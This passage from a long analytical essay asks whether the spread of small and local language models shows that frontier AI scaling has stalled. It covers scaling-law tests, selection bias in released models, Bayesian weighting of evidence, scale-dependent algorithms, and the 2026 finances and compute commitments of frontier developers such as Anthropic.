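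"Local" also has a broad meaning here, covering any model with up to 20 billion active parameters, regardless of its total. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b, which has 120 billion parameters in total, on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The OpenRouter study counts the same model as large, so the same use could count as evidence for local models in one study and for large models in the other. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the models that fitted scored between 28.5% and 42.5% on a sample of the queries. Qwen3-4B, quantised to four bits, took about 37 seconds per query.

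The main test uses single-turn queries, meaning one message followed by one answer, so it leaves out long conversations and the work of agents. It also excludes chat prompts that were not in English or were longer than 32,000 characters. For the remaining chat prompts, a local answer passed if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. That standard is lower than matching the best closed models.

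The researchers added a small test of 245 agent tasks. The best result on the Mac was 37.5% on tasks in a computer terminal and 14.2% on general assistant tasks. The same model scored only about two percentage points higher on data-centre chips, so the Mac was not the main obstacle. However, the test included no closed frontier model, so it can't show how much agent work could move to personal computers without losing quality.

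Leaving out long tasks matters more when usage is measured in tokens rather than queries. Suppose local models could handle 88.7% of queries, averaging 500 tokens each, and the other 11.3% were coding requests of 20,000 tokens each. The local models would then handle only about 16% of the tokens.

The best single local model still improved considerably, answering 23.2% of the queries in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Some of the gain may come from size, since the 2023 model had 47 billion parameters in total and the 2025 model had 120 billion. But the 2024 model had only 8 billion and answered about twice as many queries as the 2023 model. These percentages measure what local models could do rather than what people use them for. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that most queries still go to frontier models in the cloud.

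### Why people run models locally

People and companies have reasons to run models on their own devices whether or not frontier models are improving. A clinic may not want patients' records to leave the building, and an engineer at a remote site may have no reliable connection. A better cloud model would not solve either problem.

Speed is a reason to run a model locally only for some tasks. A local model avoids network delay, which helps with short jobs such as suggesting the next word. For longer answers, a phone's slow chip can easily add more delay than the network would have. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' test, the quantised model took 37 seconds per query on the iPhone and 3.5 seconds on the Mac.

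Local use can also save money, because someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. But local models don't necessarily use energy more efficiently. In one study, a data-centre chip did 11 to 20 times as much work per unit of energy when it answered 64 requests at once as when it answered one at a time. A personal device usually has only one user, so it can't gain efficiency this way.

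Many people who have a local model didn't choose it, because the manufacturer installed it. Apple can put one on millions of iPhones with a software update, which quickly raises the number of devices with a language model even if their owners keep using ChatGPT for everything. That increase is better evidence of Apple's plans and how much memory its phones have than of what users want.

Hardware can also limit local use. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that a lasting rise in memory prices could slow the spread of larger local models. Manufacturers might put less memory in cheaper phones, or buyers might keep their old phones longer. Local use could then level off even if small models were still improving quickly.

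## Can deployment data test a scaling law?

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. Counts of devices, tokens or dollars measure none of these. They show which models people choose and what they pay for them, so they can be evidence about a scaling law only under assumptions about how developers and buyers behave. Several of those assumptions are doubtful, and small models would probably have spread whether or not scaling was still improving frontier models.

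### How researchers test a scaling law

To test a scaling law, researchers fix the model design, the source of text and the rules for the training settings. They train a series of small models with different numbers of parameters and training tokens, and fit a curve to the losses. They then use the curve to predict the loss of a larger model that they left out of the fit, and compare the prediction with its actual loss.

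Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, give a detailed example. The researchers, who work at Meta, trained 134 models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. They set aside 40 of the largest or longest-trained models, fitted equations to the rest, and trained three more models with about ten times the compute of anything in the original set. The Chinchilla equation was off by an average of 0.8% within the range of the fit, but by 5.2% on the three large models. Videau and colleagues then added one constant, k, which lets size and data affect each other:

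L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla equation. Letting k vary cut the error on the three large models to 0.7%. On a second set of runs, though, the two equations had similar errors on the largest models, 2.5% and 2.3%.

The Chinchilla equation is least accurate when size and data are far out of balance, as they are in a phone-sized model trained on trillions of tokens. If such a model's loss differs from the prediction, the equation may be wrong. The percentages also understate the error, because most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text. For a model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, a 5% error is about 0.10, roughly twice as much as a tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss.

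A stricter test is to publish the forecast before the large run. Marin, a team that develops language models in the open, did this for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a scaling law for models of particle-physics data. The law predicted five larger models to within 0.7%, and the largest of them used 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

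These are good results, but Marin's largest run used 10²³ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Videau and colleagues write that frontier developers also forecast their largest runs from smaller ones, usually from compute alone. Outsiders seldom see those forecasts.

Even with good data, a careless fit can make scaling appear to slow when it hasn't. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the irreducible part of the loss can make the scaling exponent look less than half its true size. With the constants used earlier, two tenfold increases in compute take total loss from 1.97 to 1.92 and then 1.89. On a chart of total loss, progress seems to be slowing, although the removable error falls by a third each time.

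Buying a model does not test a scaling law. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to sort its email, finds that a cheaper model sorts 99% of messages just as well, and switches. The company based its decision on price, speed and whether the model did the job, and had no reason to consider loss. The frontier model may have matched its predicted loss exactly.

Published models lie somewhere in between. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses and test results for 485 of them. Researchers can learn something about scaling from such a collection because, unlike sales records, it shows what went into each model and how well the model predicts text.

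### Released models are a selected sample

Suppose a developer trains three models with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and their removable errors are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.07, as the scaling law predicts. The developer releases the first model and, a year later, a small student distilled from the third. It never releases the second and third models themselves, so customers can't see that the scaling law held. They see a small new model beating a larger old one, and some of them conclude that large training runs no longer matter.

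Selection also affects which training runs happen. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling equation to hundreds of published models to estimate how quickly training methods were improving. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much data and compute to use after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are. A developer with better methods may use far less data than a rival and still produce a model that is at least as good. Anyone who compares only the finished models will then underestimate how much the rival's extra data helped.

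A scaling law fitted to published models could be far off. In controlled experiments, b, the law's exponent for data, is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit to published models gave about 0.04. Ten times as much data removes 57% of the error that comes from limited data if b is 0.37, but only 9% if b is 0.04. A reader who took the lower figure at face value would conclude that adding data had almost stopped working, even though the models date from 2012 to 2023, when scaling was doing very well.

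Whitfill cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. But Whitfill's simulations show that selection alone could badly distort the estimate. When he set the true rate of progress in using data at 45% a year, the standard method gave estimates from 16.5% to 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods tended to use more data or less. That range depends on how much he let developers differ. The study he criticises at least had the losses and sizes of its models, which a chart of market share lacks.

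### Recipes change along with compute

A scaling experiment increases compute while keeping the training recipe the same, but commercial models differ in many ways at once. Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 70B, for example, differ in training data as well as in size and compute. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. If Qwen3 does better on a mathematics test, we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from compute.

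Only an experiment can separate these causes cleanly, because every product buyers can choose already combines a recipe with a dataset. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

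The experiment was tiny by commercial standards and measured ability with fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also think better model recipes may have helped mainly by preventing failures that appear only at great scale, which made very large runs possible. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would not show that benefit.

### Unknown compute, full marks and late adoption

Outsiders have only rough estimates of the compute that went into closed models, and the errors multiply when they compare two of them. Suppose analysts believe a new model took ten times the compute of its predecessor, but their estimate for each model could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 90. Starting from a removable error of 0.16, the scaling law would then predict an error anywhere from 0.15 to 0.07 for the new model, so almost any result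 would fit.

The same problem affects estimates of software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates for pretraining and finds margins of error stretching from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It attributes this mainly to a shortage of good data, because training compute is often unknown and benchmarks don't last long enough to show a long trend. Its author's best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

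A test with a maximum mark also hides progress near the top. If scores follow an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each generation of models adds the same amount of ability, scores could go from 50% to 88%, then to 98% and 99.8%. The gains shrink from 38 points to 10 to less than 2, although progress has not slowed. A small model two generations behind would score 88% when the frontier model scored 99.8%, and a buyer might reasonably call them nearly equal.

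Tests can exaggerate progress too. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. A customer could therefore see a sudden leap when the model's loss has improved only slightly and predictably.

Adoption also comes long after training. If returns on compute collapsed in a training run that ended in January, the developer could still release a model from an earlier run in April. Customers might test it over the summer and sign contracts in the autumn, so spending on frontier models would keep rising for the rest of the year. A very successful run could be just as hard to see if the developer spent months on safety tests before releasing the model. On-device models spread even more slowly, since many people keep a phone for several years and get a better model only when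 they replace it. Usage figures for 2026 therefore partly reflect training decisions from 2024 and 2025.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

Progress in small models could also differ from progress at the frontier because some new methods help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Switching to a mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, saving 9% of the compute, and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, saving 75%.

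Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. When estimating progress, they often assume the gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main analysis but also considers a version in which the gain grows with compute.

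The best experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same lead researcher as *The Price of Progress*. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly undemanding level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extending the two curves to the larger training runs of 2023 and adding other known improvements, the researchers estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. Two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers, and the move from Kaplan and colleagues' way of dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's. At the much smaller scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the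 total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large compute budgets much more than those with small ones. They add that a method that is very promising at scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute could miss it.

However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the results across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in scaling exponents among published models and judged their effect negligible. Whitfill's criticism is a reason to prefer the experiments, but they are too small to settle the matter. Epoch AI also objects that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that more easily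 than scale-dependent algorithms do.

Other evidence supports Gundlach and colleagues' results but is not conclusive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, partly because small models plateau earlier. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most effective innovations DeepSeek used work best at scale.

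Davidson asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off very rapid progress without more chips. He thinks scale-dependent algorithms weaken that prospect only slightly, because he expects companies to compare models only a few months apart. In his example, a company's training compute grows from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The new algorithms are about 3 times as efficient as the old ones when measured at the larger scale and might be 2.5 times as efficient at the smaller scale, so the bias is small.

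That reassurance doesn't apply to a comparison between phone models and frontier models. Grok 4 took more than 2,000 times the training compute of Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B. Over such a wide range, even if the benefit of new methods depends only modestly on scale, they could improve frontier models quickly while doing little for small ones. That dependence could also lead people to mistake a shortage of chips for a shortage of ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them.

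### How far should small models shift an opinion?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an observation should change a belief. Here, "stall" means that returns on training compute have fallen well below the scaling law, "continue" means that they have not, and "spread" means that small models have become common. The chance of a stall, given that small models have spread, is:

P(stall | spread) = P(stall) × P(spread | stall) / [P(stall) × P(spread | stall) + P(continue) × P(spread | continue)]

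The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose somebody starts with a 20% belief in a stall. They think small models would spread with probability 0.95 if scaling had stalled, since developers would put more effort into making existing abilities cheap. They also think small models would spread with probability 0.90 if scaling continued, because people would still want privacy, low prices and models that work offline. The calculation is:

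0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

The spread of small models is real, but it raises the estimated probability of a scaling stall only from 20% to about 21%. It is weak evidence for the critic's view because small models were likely to spread whether or not scaling had stalled.

A critic who wants a larger shift gets almost nothing from insisting that a stall would make small models popular. Raising that probability from 0.95 to 1 brings the final belief only to 22%. The critic has to defend a low value for the other probability, the chance that small models would have spread if scaling had continued:

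| P(spread, if stalled) | P(spread, if scaling continues) | Belief in a stall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 80% |

To conclude that a stall is as likely as not, the critic must hold that small models had only about a one-in-four chance of spreading if scaling worked. That is difficult to defend, because small models can spread even if the frontier keeps advancing. Heavy use gives developers a reason to build smaller models, large models are good for training them, and phone makers can install a model with a software update.

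The theory that models with small budgets will eventually catch up doesn't help the critic much either, because they are quite likely to catch up if scaling continues. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, they do so on ordinary tasks because better hardware and methods reach every developer, even while the leaders keep spending more. The paper accepts that frontier companies could slow this by keeping their methods secret, but argues that it would continue in the long run as long as some progress was shared.

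A critic also can't make the case by piling up examples. Ten independent reports about small models, each favouring a stall by the same ratio of 0.95 to 0.90, would together raise the belief in a stall from 20% to 30%. But a download chart, a survey and a new phone with a built-in model mostly reflect the same trend, so the reports after the first add little.

One more specific observation can be much stronger evidence than many vague ones. Suppose the score gap between frontier models and the best small ones has an 80% chance of shrinking over two years if scaling has stalled, and a 20% chance if it continues. Seeing the gap shrink would then raise a 20% belief in a stall to 50%, and seeing it stay open would lower that belief to about 6%. These probabilities are also invented and open to dispute, but the gap should at least behave differently in the two cases.

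### Observations that would separate the explanations

Frontier training could slow because chips are scarce, customers have what they need or developers decide to hold back, so "stall" and "continue" are not the only possible explanations. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each observation would be under each of these five explanations.

| Observation | Scaling continues | Returns fall below the law | Supply limits compute | Most demand is satisfied | Developers pause deliberately | Does it separate them? |
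|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models spread | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| A fixed level of ability gets cheaper | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| One new flagship disappoints users | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Hardly |
| The largest training runs stop growing | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely | **Partly:** counts against continued scaling |
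| The score gap shrinks over several releases | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely, if the pause is long | **Partly:** counts against continued scaling |
| Large runs keep missing forecasts made in advance with the same recipe | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Yes:** points to falling returns |
| Developers pay more for chips and still can't get enough for planned runs | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | **Yes:** points to short supply |
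| Buyers ignore a clearly better model at the same price and speed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | **Yes:** points to satisfied demand |
| Developers stop runs despite having chips and good forecasts, then resume after safety work | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | **Yes:** points to a deliberate pause |

Deployment data bear directly on only one of the explanations, satisfied demand, and only with the right comparison. A customer who moves from an expensive frontier model to a cheap one shows that the extra quality was worth less to them than the extra price. To learn whether the extra quality still has any value to them, we'd have to see which model they chose when price and speed were the same.

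One disappointing release, such as GPT-4.5, is weak evidence that frontier scaling is slowing. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) asked whether returns from pretraining were mostly dead. The increase in compute might instead have been too small to look impressive, or OpenAI might not have applied reinforcement learning to the model well. Users would have been equally underwhelmed in all three cases, but OpenAI could have distinguished them by comparing the model's loss with the loss it had forecast and by giving the model better post-training.

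Several of the explanations can be true at once. The training pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes hold back, but a company that pauses for safety may also be short of chips. Falling returns and satisfied demand can also look alike, because when a customer sees no benefit from a new model, the task may be easy or the model may have barely improved. Testing the old and new models on harder work would help distinguish these two cases.

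### Small models don't prove that scaling is healthy

Optimists about scaling sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. They point out that good small models learn from large ones, and take each impressive phone model as a sign that larger training runs still bring worthwhile gains. With the probabilities used above, the spread of small models would lower an optimist's belief in continued scaling from 80% to 79%. To raise it to 95%, the optimist would have to claim that small models had only about a 19% chance of spreading if returns had fallen below what the law predicts.

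That claim is no easier to defend than the critic's, because developers could go on distilling from their existing teachers after a stall.

Falling prices have the same weakness. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, distillation accounts for most of the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability. If so, the trend reflects how efficiently developers transfer abilities that some model already has, and it is weak evidence about whether the next large training run will produce new abilities.

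Some improvements to small models may not work at the frontier. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that carefully filtering training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han suspect something similar, because a large model can absorb low-quality text that a small one has little room for. A phone model that improved through better filtering would be a worthwhile product, but its improvement would not be evidence about larger training runs.

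A small model could provide better evidence if its developer disclosed more. For example, the developer could train two students of the same size with the same recipe, one from last year's teacher and one from this year's, and test them on problems that last year's teacher could not solve. If only the second student solved them, the improvement must have come from the new teacher. To attribute the improvement to training compute, the developer would still have to show that the new teacher was better because of its larger training run and not because of better data.

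## Could a turn to cheaper models slow frontier training later?

The popularity of cheap models could be a symptom of slower frontier scaling, if customers choose them because the best models have stopped improving. It could also cause a slowdown, if cheap models take the revenue that developers need for larger training runs. That could happen even if every scaling law held, and growth in training compute today does not rule out a later slowdown.

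The argument has four steps:

1. Cheaper models become good enough for most work.
2. Customers stop paying much more for a frontier model.
3. Frontier developers' revenue grows more slowly.
4. Investors and lenders provide less money, so developers train smaller models or train them for less time.

The usage figures from Ramp and Enterprise Technology Research give the first step some support, but only for cheaper models, which are not necessarily small. The other three steps need separate evidence.

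### The case for a funding squeeze

Andy Kessler of The Wall Street Journal makes the most dramatic version of the argument in his October 2026 column, *How the AI Boom Ends*. He cites investor Steve Jurvetson's rule of thumb that a new technology often replaces an old one when it is ten times better or cheaper. Kessler reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 to $2 per million input tokens for some models, while comparable Chinese open-weight models cost 6 to 12 cents.

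Kessler expects prices to collapse, halting data-centre projects and leaving borrowers unable to repay their debts, even as people use more tokens. His precedent is Global Crossing, a telecoms company that failed while demand for the internet was growing, because prices fell too fast for a company with so much debt. He gives no date, calls current demand "gangbusters", and accepts that training will still need data centres. His forecast is about the construction boom, but training would suffer too, because it relies on the same chips and investors.

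Parmy Olson is more cautious in her Bloomberg Opinion column from the same month. She notes that frontier models are getting more expensive to build while the price of using AI falls, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on computing by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 50% on the previous quarter, after growth of 140% earlier in the year. Olson calls this "hardly a disaster", since 50% a quarter is about fivefold a year, but she questions whether anyone can sustain that pace when more businesses are choosing models that are merely good enough.

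Others had already expected financial pressure on AI developers. In June, Marcus argued in *The Generative AI Fizzle™* that language models had become commodities because no developer had a lasting technical advantage. He suggested that AI valuations might decline slowly instead of crashing, though he did not rule out a crash. In July, Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reported discounts of up to 75% and $570 billion of new AI debt in 2026.

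### Do frontier models still earn a premium?

The accounts Anthropic had to publish before first selling shares to the public in November 2026 show little sign that customers have stopped paying extra for frontier models. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Some of these may have been mid-priced, so the figure shows a preference for new models, not necessarily for the largest. Grandhi adds that the coding tool Claude Code is driving spending as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, the kind of work small models do worst.

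Anthropic's profit margin also rose. The company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* (2026) gives a gross margin of 40% for 2025. The two figures may count costs differently, but a shrinking premium should have pushed the margin down.

A margin of 85% leaves competitors plenty of room to charge less. Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices, and Grandhi notes that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract. This suggests the premium is under pressure, but there is no evidence yet that it has disappeared.

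### How sharply has revenue growth slowed?

The figures in Olson's column came from an investor meeting and were nearly right. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which covers the amended accounts of 2 November, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47%. The earlier revenue and operating results in the table come from the same article and from Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The first-quarter growth rate comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Retracts Reported $70–$80 IPO Price Range, Says Pricing Update Is Coming*.

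| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Estimated compute spending | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | 132% | $3.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | $10 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, so the company's larger size doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

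Cheaper competitors are one possible reason for the slowdown. Another is that Anthropic turned some customers away. Grandhi reports that in August the company cut off customers who had broken its rules, and that they had supplied 5–7% of its revenue from January to September. Business Standard describes these sales as distillation. But 7% of nine months' revenue is $2.3 billion, and adding all of it to the third quarter would raise growth to only 67%. Most of the slowdown must have other causes, such as lower prices, stronger competition from OpenAI or the end of an exceptional half-year.

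The compute column is an estimate. By Grandhi's figures, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year and earned $2.08 in revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, which implies about $5.6 billion in compute spending that quarter. Business Standard reports $1.70 per dollar for the third quarter, which implies about $10 billion. Financial Express reports an increase in nine-month costs that implies nearly the same amount. Anthropic's compute spending therefore grew by about 80% in the third quarter, while its revenue growth fell to 47%. Slower revenue growth had not reduced its compute spending by September.

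One company's results can't answer this question for the whole industry, and these are incomplete. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* reports that Anthropic has historically counted the full value of sales through cloud companies as revenue, although it doesn't receive all of it. Grandhi says 48% of revenue passed through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic had less to spend on training than its revenue suggests.

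### The Jevons paradox

Falling prices don't necessarily reduce revenue. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. Economists now call this effect the Jevons paradox. Olson writes that AI boosters often cite it.

Greater use is not enough to protect revenue, however. Kessler replies that if prices fall by 90%, demand must rise by 900% just to keep revenue level. His arithmetic is right, since a tenth of the price times ten times the use gives the same total. More generally, if the response of demand to price is steady:

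revenue after ÷ revenue before = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

Here e is the price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price falls by 90%. If e is 0.8, use rises 6.3-fold and revenue falls by 37%. If e is 1.2, use rises nearly 16-fold and revenue grows by 58%. The Jevons paradox helps developers only if e is above 1, and nobody has a reliable estimate of e for frontier models.

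The effect on training budgets also depends on why prices fall. A company with Anthropic's margin spends $15 of every $100 in revenue on serving customers. If its prices fall by 90% and use rises tenfold, revenue is still $100. If better chips and software have also cut the cost of each token by 90%, the company still has $85 for training and everything else. But if competition has forced prices down while the cost of each token stayed the same, serving ten times as many tokens costs $150, and the company loses $50 before spending anything on training. Kessler's break-even point therefore makes developers' finances look better than they are when the price cut comes from competition alone.

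Cheap tokens could also multiply the use of open-weight models without bringing any money to the companies that train frontier models.

### Is demand outrunning the supply of chips?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold. To estimate capacity, it calculated how many tokens Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, could produce if it ran on every Nvidia Blackwell chip sold in two common server designs by the end of 2025. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, which is more typical of a long session with a coding agent.

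Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as engineers at the biggest technology companies. Capacity for short requests is plentiful, so the shortage would mainly affect long ones. The analysis also lacks data on the size of the models that produced the tokens it counts, and prices changed during the period, so some of the tenfold growth may be a response to cheaper tokens.

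Later evidence is mixed. By November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the May estimate. Yet an Epoch AI (2026) overview of AI chips, updated that month, still describes demand as exceeding supply. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a chip also rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, which is hard to explain if customers had lost interest in computing power.

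A shortage would also push everyday users to smaller models, because other customers would outbid them for the large ones. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and developers to reserve them for valuable work such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Usage figures could look the same as in Kessler's story, but frontier developers would earn more.

### Have investors started to withdraw?

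Investors became more nervous in the autumn. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, reports that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. He says nobody knows whether this is a real turning point. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

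Anthropic's share sale is strong evidence against a general withdrawal by investors. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow*, reports that potential investors were discussing a valuation of $1.1–1.3 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some had expected. But demand was high enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share, above its planned range of $70–78. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that the shares rose on a day when American stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

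About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The two sums together would pay for more than two and a half years of compute at the third-quarter rate.

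Much of the money for computing comes from companies with other businesses. Google and Meta can pay for their own frontier models out of advertising, and Olson thinks the big cloud companies could survive a downturn more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. But they can also make money by hosting cheap models, so their income doesn't guarantee that they will keep training frontier models. They also have less money to spare than before. Epoch AI estimated in May that capital spending, which is approaching $1 trillion a year for AI, already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the build-out. Cyprus Mail reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares.

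Lenders have been willing to take some of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Of the $34.5 billion lent for chips, $30 billion is partly protected by the chip company Broadcom, which would cover some of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The analysis dates from August, before the worst of the sell-off. It also describes guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which would probably be in trouble themselves if demand for AI collapsed.

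### How long would contracts delay the effect?

Spending plans were still rising in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute during the year, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic reported commitments of $518 billion in its first prospectus and $895.4 billion in the amended one, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, the larger figure would be about $90 billion a year, more than twice the company's current compute spending.

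Some of these commitments are much easier to escape than others. The terms below come from AI Central, Epoch AI and Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026).

| Anthropic's commitment | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Leased Google-designed chips | $34.5 billion of debt | Five years |
| Data-centre space at Lake Mariner, leased through Fluidstack | $3.2 billion of debt | Ten years from delivery |
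| SpaceX data centres, as of May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

The leased chips are due to arrive in stages, with most of the money paid out by summer 2027. If funding tightened early in 2027, Anthropic would probably sign fewer new contracts immediately, but growth in its computing capacity might not slow noticeably until 2028 or later. Epoch AI adds that even flat spending on chips would keep increasing the total stock of compute for years, because companies would add new chips faster than old ones wore out.

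Training could slow sooner than that, because the contracts commit a developer to paying for chips but not to using them for training. A company short of cash could move chips from research to paying customers within weeks. It could also cut experiments first and protect its largest training run, since final runs have taken up only a small part of compute spending. If demand fell instead, Anthropic would have idle chips that it had to pay for anyway, and training on them would cost little extra. Weak sales could therefore increase training for a while, then cause a sharper fall when the contracts ended or the company could no longer pay.

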